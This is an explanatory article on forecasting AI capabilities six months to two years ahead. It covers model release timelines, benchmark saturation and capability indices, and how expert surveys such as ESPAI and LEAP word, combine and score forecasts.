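# Forecasting AI capabilities one to two model generations ahead: what researchers expect, how they are asked, and how often they have been right

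## What it means to look one or two model generations ahead

A near-term forecast of AI capabilities is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do between about six months and two years from now. These systems are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long jobs on a computer by themselves. Most of the leading models are built by three American companies, OpenAI (the GPT series), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Academics, professional forecasters, economists and the companies' own staff publish forecasts about the next models, and governments and firms use these forecasts when deciding what to regulate, fund or teach.

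People in the field often describe how far ahead they are forecasting in "model generations", where one generation is the step from one leading model to its main successor. The term is convenient but a poor unit, because companies choose version names for marketing reasons. To compare two forecasts, one first has to convert generations into months.

### From version names to months

The table lists models whose names include a new whole number. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Fortune (2024) dates the launch of Claude 3 to March 2024. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covers the newest OpenAI generation, and CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* covers the newest Google generation.

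| Company | Model | Release | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | |
| | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | July 2023 | |
| | Claude 3 | March 2024 | 8 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 14–15 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | |
| | Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | 12 |
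| | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 11 |

The latest whole-number step took about a year at all three companies. The 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 were longer, but OpenAI released two other models in that time, GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December 2024, each a leading model on release. o1 was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Neither model's name indicated how large the step was.

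Releases that share a whole version number come at shorter and less regular intervals than whole-number releases. Claude Opus 4.5 came six months after Opus 4. OpenAI's president called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", but GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, on 17 November 2026, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

Counting every release makes the pace look much faster. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, puts the average gap between releases from OpenAI and Anthropic at 73 days in 2023 and 18 days in 2026. The American journalist Mark Sullivan looked at similar counts in an article that appeared in Arabic as *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026). He found that Anthropic went from one flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 to one every 26 days in the second, but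 that the time between wholly new flagships hardly changed during the year at either company. Many of the extra releases repackage an existing model at a lower price or for a narrower use. An analyst at the research firm Gartner also told Sullivan's magazine that companies time releases to hold market share and to shape what investors expect. The number of releases is therefore a poor measure of how fast capabilities improve, and the roughly yearly step is a better one.

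Competition has changed more than the yearly step has. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's combined ranking for about a year. The longest lead since then, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Forecasting "the best available model" now means forecasting the progress of several companies at once.

"One or two generations ahead" can then mean a fixed range of six months to two years. Six months covers one short step, such as the one from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, and two years covers two full steps at the pace of 2025 and 2026.

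### What a forecast can be about

A capability forecast can be about a test score, whether a system completes a particular task, or a result in the wider world such as revenue.

Benchmark scores are the easiest to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from history to genetics to international law. Random guessing would earn 25%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. That left little room for improvement. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

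MMLU had reached saturation, the point at which models score so near a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates them. Much harder tests have since become saturated too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Forecasters who ask what the best score will be in eighteen months learn nothing about the pace of progress if models reach the maximum after six.

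METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group in Berkeley, California, built a measure with a longer scale. It paid programmers to do software tasks, timed them, and gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, either 50% or 80%. According to Lee, the time horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which fits a doubling every six or seven months.

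A twelve-hour job is easier to picture than a score of 90%, but the number is much less certain than it looks. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and too few remained to show where it fails. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or less could have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20. METR could add longer tasks, but it pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if an experienced programmer would take the job at all. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) already treated the time horizon as saturated.

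A capabilities index avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one score. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Combining benchmarks works because models that do well on one tend to do well on others, even in unrelated subjects, though Epoch AI is unsure why. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162 (90% interval 159 to 166).

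The index also shows that version numbers are a poor measure of progress. Scores rose by 7 points from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and by 12 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, though the version number rose by half a step each time. Scores rose by 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Index scores can also be hard to compare. Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in, and an earlier table has Fable 5 at 161. Other organisations use different scales. Mynavi News reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. The order can change with the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work. A forecast that the best model will gain ten points means little unless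 the forecaster names the measure, its version and the date of the data.

Forecasts about a single task don't need a scale. A forecaster might ask whether, by a given date, an AI agent will have run a shop at a profit for a year. An AI agent already owns and operates a real café, which is Epoch AI's favourite example of a realistic test. People who have never heard of a benchmark can understand the answer to such a question, but it loses detail because a near miss and a total failure both count as "no". People can also disagree about what counts as done.

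Economic results matter most to planners and are the hardest to tie to capability. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported that Anthropic reached its end-of-2026 target of $30 billion in annualised revenue eight months early. A target is not quite a forecast, since a company may set one low on purpose, but this one came from the people with the closest view of the product. Revenue also depends on prices, competitors, computing capacity and customers' habits, as well as on what a model can do. Epoch AI's polling, for instance, finds that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

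A score also leaves out cost. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. The lower cost may well matter more to an economist than the higher score.

### Who makes the forecasts, and what they can see

Five groups supply most of these forecasts. They overlap somewhat (a company researcher may also publish at academic conferences), but each has a different view.

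Large surveys reach published academic researchers, because conference proceedings provide a public list of their names. These researchers understand the methods and know in detail where systems fail in their own specialty, but they mostly see public models and published papers. A paper that took a year to write and review describes models about one generation old, and few academics know anything about what a company is training now.

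Company staff can see models before release, which can matter a great deal for forecasting. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that growth in its index rose from 6 points a year to 14 with reasoning models. The people who built them had reason to expect this change in the trend, which nobody could have predicted from the public scores.

Unreleased models are at least a few months ahead of public ones. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, gave only selected organisations access, and released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June. Both gaps are measured from the announcement, so staff had a longer head start than that. Two to four months of foresight covers between a third and two-thirds of a six-month forecast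 but at most a sixth of a two-year one, which is a reason to expect insiders to have less of an advantage on longer forecasts.

Staff see their own company's models but not their rivals', and many hold shares whose value depends on what the public expects. They also don't always know their own company's release schedule. Google's chief executive said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June 2026, but CNA reports that the company announced in September that it no longer planned to release the model.

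Evaluation researchers, such as those at METR and Epoch AI, test models from many companies side by side, sometimes before release. They know especially well how noisy the measures are. They can judge models best on self-contained tasks that are easy to grade, and less well on the messy work that makes up most jobs. They also depend on the companies for access, and Epoch AI calls the leading ones "somewhat opaque to outside observers".

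Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve by a set date, usually about subjects like elections and wars. Most are not AI specialists and work only from public information. They are practiced at putting numbers on uncertainty, and they habitually ask how often similar things have happened before, which helps less when a technology has few precedents.

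Economists study how technology affects wages, prices, and productivity, and how fast firms adopted earlier technologies. They rarely have their own view on what the next model will do. Many assume a capability level and work out what would follow from it, so their results depend on how accurate that assumption is.

### Why planners want this range

Institutions change more slowly than models. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that had none. Budgets have a shorter cycle, but ministries still plan their spending many months before the money goes out.

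Training programmes face the same problem. A two-year course that opened in September 2024 began the month OpenAI released its first reasoning models, when the best ECI score was about 137. By the time its students finished in June 2026, the month Claude Fable 5 was released, the best score was 162. Whoever wrote the syllabus was forecasting AI capabilities two years ahead, perhaps without realising it.

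Software developers adapt far more quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, which hosts web applications, in which AI models have a half-life of six weeks. These are a vendor's figures, and Vercel's customers can switch models far more easily than a tax office can. But even developers have trouble planning projects of ordinary length. A developer in Bengaluru told Mint (*Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?*) that he used to be able to plan with some confidence for a job that needed five engineers for six months. Two model releases later, he said, one or two people might be able to do it.

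Most public bodies cannot change their plans in response to a forecast that looks less than six months ahead. A forecast that looks more than two years ahead has to cover models that no company has designed yet, and people discover its errors too late to correct the plans based on it.

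## How researchers are asked, and what the wording does to the answers

Elicitation means getting forecasts from people through structured questions. The organizers choose whom to ask, how to word the questions, how to combine the answers and, once the forecast date has passed, how to score them. Each choice can change the result, sometimes by decades.

Most of the examples below come from two projects. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a survey of published researchers that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research project, led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys the same people every month.

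### Choosing whom to ask

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 15% took part, 2,778 people in all. People with strong opinions can be more likely to answer a voluntary survey. According to Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, the team tried to limit this bias by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", paying each respondent $50 and sending many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. However, people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia replied less often than average and expected advanced AI sooner, so the survey's forecasts may be slightly later than those of a representative sample.

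LEAP recruits experts a policymaker would be likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three monthly waves, in which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 14% of the invited experts but 28% of those who responded, while staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the invited experts but only 8% of those who responded.

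The institute corrected for this by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, so that the sample roughly matched the invitation list. The main results hardly changed, which is good evidence that effective altruists did not skew them. It is weaker evidence that the shortage of company staff made no difference, because the correction assumes that employees who did not respond would have answered like the few who did.

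### Writing a question that someone can settle

LEAP asked for the highest accuracy that any AI model would achieve on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Answers to that question can be checked, unlike answers to "How good will AI be at mathematics in two years?" LEAP named Epoch AI as the source of the score and left out the hardest tier, which Epoch AI was still adding. It also explained what would happen if Epoch AI stopped publishing, changed the problems, or found that a model had been trained on them. In most of those cases, at least three outside experts would help to decide. Panelists could read these rules before they answered.

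Respondents can misread even carefully worded questions. Grace's team tests its questions on people who think aloud as they take the survey, to check whether they understand the words as intended. LEAP had to throw out a question about AI tutoring in schools because forecasters read it in opposite ways.

The choice between asking when a task will be "feasible" and when it will be "achieved" matters especially for short forecasts. The 2016 ESPAI used "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on another survey of machine learning researchers, used "achieved and made public". A task that is feasible today might take a lab eleven months to achieve and a few more to release. That delay is trivial for a forecast forty years ahead but could account for most of the answer in a forecast eighteen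 months ahead.

Panelists also see a baseline, the latest known value of whatever they are forecasting. For FrontierMath it was 19%, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025. A baseline saves panelists from having to guess the current value, but a wrong one misleads the whole panel. LEAP told panelists that generative AI assisted about 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the same study implied about 4%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the baseline they saw but only a little over four times the revised one. Nobody knows whether panelists shown the revised figure would still have forecast 18% or would have raised their forecast to keep the ninefold increase.

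Baselines also go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, with a baseline of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so panelists who answered in the last three days could have known of a result about twice the baseline.

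### Asking for a probability, a range or a year

Forecasters answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. When the answer is a number, a single best guess doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so LEAP usually asks for a quantile forecast, which is a set of values with stated chances of being exceeded. For example, a panelist who gives 40, 60 and 75 as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a benchmark score sees a one-in-four chance of a score below 40 and a one-in-four chance of a score above 75. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts explained 51% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty explained the other 49%, which a survey that collected only best guesses would have missed.

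Forecasters can also make predictions assuming that some other event has happened, as in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

Questions about when something will happen come in two forms. A fixed-year question gives a year and asks for the probability ("How likely is this by 2028?"), while a fixed-probability question gives a probability and asks for the year ("By what year is this 50% likely?"). The two are logically equivalent, so someone who thinks an event is 50% likely by 2040 should answer "50%" when given 2040 and "2040" when given 50%. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, reports that the form affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey.

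In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned half of the respondents to each form for the whole survey (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024), so a large gap between the two halves must come from the wording. Adamczewski published the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The table gives the medians for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also includes *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a survey that used both forms to ask 582 AI researchers when an AI system would be able to perceive and feel.

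| Survey | Median answers when the probability was fixed | Median answers when the year was fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| Dreksler and colleagues, AI with subjective experience | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2100 | 1% in 2024, 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 |

In the ESPAI, researchers who had to name a year for 50% put it 20 years away. Researchers who had to name a probability only reached 50% at 40 years. The pattern was similar for single occupations. When the question was how likely machines were to be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those who had to name the year for 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. (A change in what the question is about can have an even larger effect: the 2023 survey's headline date for automating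 all occupations was 69 years later than its date for all tasks.)

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two forms of the question (p = 0.88, where the usual threshold is below 0.05). The raw medians from the two forms agree well until mid-century and differ only at the end, where 2100 corresponds to 90% in one form and 70% in the other.

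One likely cause of that late gap is that respondents couldn't answer "never" to the fixed-probability question. On average, the AI researchers in the survey gave a 29% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that can't truthfully name a year by which subjective experience is 90% likely, so any year they enter will be too early. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made the fixed-probability forecasts less reliable. It can't explain all of the difference in the ESPAI, where answers to the question forms already differ at the 10% level.

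A more basic problem is that these long-range questions don't cover the next one or two years. The shortest fixed-year question about HLMI was ten years out. To get a two-year forecast, an analyst has to fit a curve through each person's three answers, and the part of the curve before the first answer is mostly an assumption. Murphy and colleagues point out that such curves generally leave no room for sudden jumps. The curves also don't always match the answers people gave. The ESPAI team used a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters and so can't fit every set of three answers exactly. Adamczewski found a respondent who had said 90% within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. These errors made little difference to the combined result, but that result is about decades rather than the next year or two.

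It is better to ask about near-term years directly. The survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* asked about one, five and ten years ahead, so its one-year forecast comes straight from the answers, without a fitted curve. Fixed years also suit planners, who usually have a date already (the end of a budget, the start of a course) and need to know how likely something is by then. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on whether fixed-year questions give more accurate forecasts. Grace's team still uses both fixed-year and fixed-probability questions and reports the gap between the answers, which at least shows readers how much the forecasts depend on the wording.

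Wording can also affect estimates of very small probabilities. Grace describes a 2023 experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of human extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that ESPAI respondents who typed "5%" meant something that tiny, since even those who felt they had to enter a whole number could have typed 0 or 1. Grace also knows of only one experiment that found the effect. Still, researchers asking about an unlikely but serious capability in the next model would be wise to try both formats.

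### Reasons and revisions

LEAP asks for a written reason with each forecast. The experts' reasons averaged 92 words, and superforecasters tended to write more. Without the reasons, a reader couldn't tell if one person answered 30% because they expected a shortage of computing power and another because they thought the benchmark had faulty questions. The institute gives prizes for the best reasons and keeps the judging criteria secret so that nobody can write to please the judges. It has also used written answers to develop new questions. In the first wave, panelists described in their own words what AI systems were bad at. The institute listed the most common answers, and in the second wave it asked what share of the panel would still consider each one a serious limitation in 2030.

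Some elicitations then let people discuss and revise their answers. In the classic version, the Delphi method, participants see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons and then answer again. LEAP has no such round, but panelists can edit an answer for a short time after a wave opens and compare their forecasts with the group's once the institute publishes the results. LEAP also repeats some questions, and 264 experts and superforecasters have now answered the same question about AI's effect on society twice, nine months apart.

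Discussion among forecasters spreads information, but it can also spread mistakes. A crowd's average is accurate largely because individual errors cancel out, and they stop cancelling when everyone has listened to the same confident person. An organiser can get both independent answers and shared information by collecting a private answer from each forecaster before the discussion and another after it.

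### Combining the answers

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 5%, 20% and 60%. The median, the middle answer, is 20%. The mean is 28%.

A less familiar method is the geometric mean of odds. Each probability is converted into odds by dividing it by the chance that the event doesn't happen, so the three forecasts become 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying these gives 0.0197, and the cube root, used because there are three forecasts, is 0.27. Dividing 0.27 by 1.27 converts this back to a probability of 21%.

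The methods of combining forecasts differ mainly in how they treat extreme answers. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The mean barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, although one forecast is ten times lower. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the forecaster has good grounds for saying 0.1%, and a drawback if the forecaster is overconfident. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. Many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski had to cap the extreme answers before using this method, and the choice of cap changed the result a great deal.

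Averaging years is worse than averaging probabilities, because a few extreme answers can dominate the mean. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for when HLMI would be 90% likely was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers. The median avoids this problem and gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities. Adamczewski chose it for that reason, but had very low confidence that it improved on the mean of probabilities, which the ESPAI team had used.

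LEAP reports medians for most questions. A median doesn't show how much the answers vary, so planners also need the range covered by the middle half of the answers. The experts' median forecast for the share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030 was 18%, but a quarter of them said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more.

### Scoring the forecasts

Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 (0.9 squared) and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49, so the 10% forecast does worse by 0.32. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.09, and the 10% forecast does better by 0.08.

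Under this scoring rule, researchers get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a researcher believes that an event is 30% likely. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.21, because 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says 10% to look sceptical, or 50% to look open-minded, it is 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

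LEAP scores quantile forecasts with a rule often called the pinball loss. The penalty is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, multiplied by the percentile (as a fraction) if the outcome is higher than the forecast, or by one minus the percentile if it is lower. Suppose the best score on some benchmark turns out to be 82. A forecaster who gave 60 as the 90th percentile was 22 points too low and gets a penalty of 0.9 × 22 = 19.8. One who gave 90 was 8 points too high and gets a penalty of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The rule penalizes the low forecast more heavily because outcomes should rarely exceed a 90th percentile. Naming 100 every time to be safe would bring a penalty of 1.8 here, so the rule also slightly penalizes vague forecasts.

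There is a real risk that forecasters in this field set their upper percentiles too low. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that benchmark scores outpaced most LEAP panelists' near-term expectations.

One bad score is weak evidence that a forecaster is poor, since events with a 10% chance do happen. Judging a forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, takes many questions. The outcomes of AI questions also tend to be correlated. One unexpectedly strong model can beat the forecasts on a dozen benchmarks in the same week, and a forecaster's dozen bad scores then reflect one mistake.

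How respondents are paid also matters. The ESPAI's $50 payment did not depend on accuracy. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and adds prizes for accurate forecasts. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top few can tempt people to exaggerate, because cautious forecasters rarely come first.

### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

Scoring requires an outcome, and the broadest questions about AI don't have an obvious one. In its first wave, LEAP described three versions of the end of 2030:

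- **Slow progress:** AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robots can do those chores in any American home.
- **Rapid progress:** No freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and an AI agent can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

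No official statistic will show which scenario came closest. The institute therefore planned to ask its own panel in December 2030, and in 2025 it asked panelists to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario. In November 2025 it reported the predicted percentages as probabilities. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

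Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, had as a first objection that the institute left out the words "best matching" in some of its statements about the numbers. Those words matter because a panelist who expects AI to end up somewhat closer to the rapid description than to the moderate one should choose "rapid", even if most of what it describes never happens. The institute agreed to add the qualification.

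The more serious objection was that the numbers weren't probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, makes the case in detail. Suppose a panelist believes that rapid progress is 23% likely. She also thinks that the panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, and would wrongly see it 20% of the time when it hadn't happened. She should then put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2).

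LEAP's question was different again, because it asked for a share of people. A panelist might think that 49 of 57 people would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 13 would if it weren't. Under the squared-error scoring that LEAP uses for single numbers, her best answer is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, which comes to about 21 people, or 37% of the panel. (The post has 35%, slightly less than its own inputs give.) But she doesn't expect that result, since she thinks the number will be either 49 or 13.

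The share also doesn't reveal what panelists believe. As titotal points out, one person might answer 50% because rapid progress looks like a coin toss, and another because the panel seems likely to vote at random. If panelists trusted the panel completely, the published 23% means they gave rapid progress a 23% chance. If they expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress was rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise, the same figure means they gave it only about a 4% chance.

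Ezra Karger and Connacher Murphy of the institute replied to titotal that they wanted a question they could score, because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also said they trust the panel as a whole more than any one member. Karger gave the example of a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens, but who can still make a useful and checkable prediction about what his peers will say. They added that this question had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which was supported by several pieces of evidence.

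The last argument is fair, and titotal accepted it. The need for a score is a good reason to include a question about the panel, but it doesn't justify leaving out the direct one. The same LEAP wave included a question that nobody can score, about AI's overall impact by 2040, which the institute said it would never resolve.

The institute corrected its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". That describes the question accurately, but it's unclear how respondents understood it. The scenarios ran to several pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. The 23% is therefore not a reliable measure of how likely the experts think rapid progress is.

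Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal, and that panelists who expected less had no option to choose. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, the median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. The complaint is stronger for robots than for software. METR estimated a twelve-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which is already longer than the slow scenario's eight-hour jobs, although METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work.

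As a remedy, titotal suggests asking people directly how likely each scenario is, how likely the panel is to choose it, and what share of the panel would agree with them if it came true. The institute can score answers to the last two questions, and the first gives readers what they wanted to know. LEAP's spring 2026 wave partly did this. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and it defined the term in detail. The answer is a real probability, but still about the panel's verdict.

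### Asking people who can't tell all they know

Staff at AI companies are difficult to survey because a truthful answer can reveal confidential information. If outsiders expect the next model to score 40% on a benchmark and an employee who has seen the results answers 80%, anyone who reads her answer learns something about an unreleased model. She can avoid this by skipping the question, which the survey's organiser can see, or by answering as if she knew only what is public, which the organiser can't see.

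Several LEAP panelists skip questions because they have inside information. This is common enough that the institute allowed for it when screening out careless respondents. Because someone who skips several questions will finish early, the institute excludes people only if they are unusually fast and also write almost nothing. Skipping is the honourable choice, but it removes the best-informed answers from the questions where they would differ most from everyone else's. Reweighting raised the share of top-company staff in the first wave from 8% to 16%, but it did so by giving more weight to those who replied, so it didn't recover the missing answers.

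Prizes for accuracy sharpen the conflict because they reward people for using everything they know, though few employees are likely to risk their jobs for a small sum. Without prizes, people may use their answers to express what they want, a danger Murphy and colleagues mention for surveys in general. An employee with shares in the company may prefer to sound optimistic, and one worried about safety may want to raise the alarm.

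Anonymity helps with that second problem, because people whose names will never appear have less reason to please an employer or impress colleagues. It doesn't remove a duty of confidentiality, though, and the average answer of five people from one company could reveal nearly as much as a signed statement. Full anonymity also makes it impossible to check anyone's record. An organiser can get around these limits by keeping a private code for each person, pooling staff from several companies, and publishing only after the models are out. However, that delay could make a six-month forecast much less useful.

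A survey organiser could also ask employees what their peers expect. One commenter on titotal's post noted that researchers often use such third-person questions to get franker answers on sensitive subjects. The organiser would then have to treat the answers as being about the peers, which LEAP's report failed to do.

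## Large surveys of published AI researchers

Published researchers are much easier to survey than company staff. AI Impacts has kept most of the questions in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) almost identical since 2016, so the four rounds show how researchers' expectations changed over eight years. Some of the events whose timing respondents predicted have since happened.

### The four rounds

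In 2016 AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to take its survey. In 2022 it invited a random half of those who had published there most recently, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. For the 2024 round it sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at those six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian business news site, 2,052 people (10%) replied. AI Impacts had invited nearly a quarter of them by mistake, which left 1,580 to analyse.

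The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI, when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and of full automation of labour, when the same would be true of every occupation.

| Round | Answers | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
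| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(The 2022 date for HLMI was 2059 in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and later corrections to the data moved it by a year.)

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. The new venues don't explain the jump, because the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML gave much the same answers as everyone else. All three revisions brought the date closer. Forecasters who use everything they know should move their dates later about as often as earlier, so this pattern suggests that researchers were slow to react to progress, although three revisions are little evidence.

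AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. That delay is longer than one model generation and, at the recent pace, closer to two. OpenAI released o1 in the month of the survey and GPT-6 Astra in the month the results were published. A two-year forecast from that round had only three months left to run when people outside the project could first use it. AI Impacts published the 2023 results within three months, so the method doesn't require such a long delay.

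### Fifty-six years between tasks and occupations

The 2024 respondents expected full automation of labour 56 years after HLMI, and in earlier rounds the gap was more than 60 years. But an occupation consists of tasks, so HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, should also be able to do every occupation. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should have held the same views on average.

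*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, suggests several causes but cannot confirm any of them. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations first had to estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may not have considered physical work until they read the word "occupations". Others may have estimated when employers would replace people, though the question told them to consider only feasibility.

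The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, was less charitable, concluding that respondents were choosing not to think very hard about the question. Taken literally, the two dates describe a world in which AI does everything better than people, including AI research, yet some jobs have still not been automated two human generations later.

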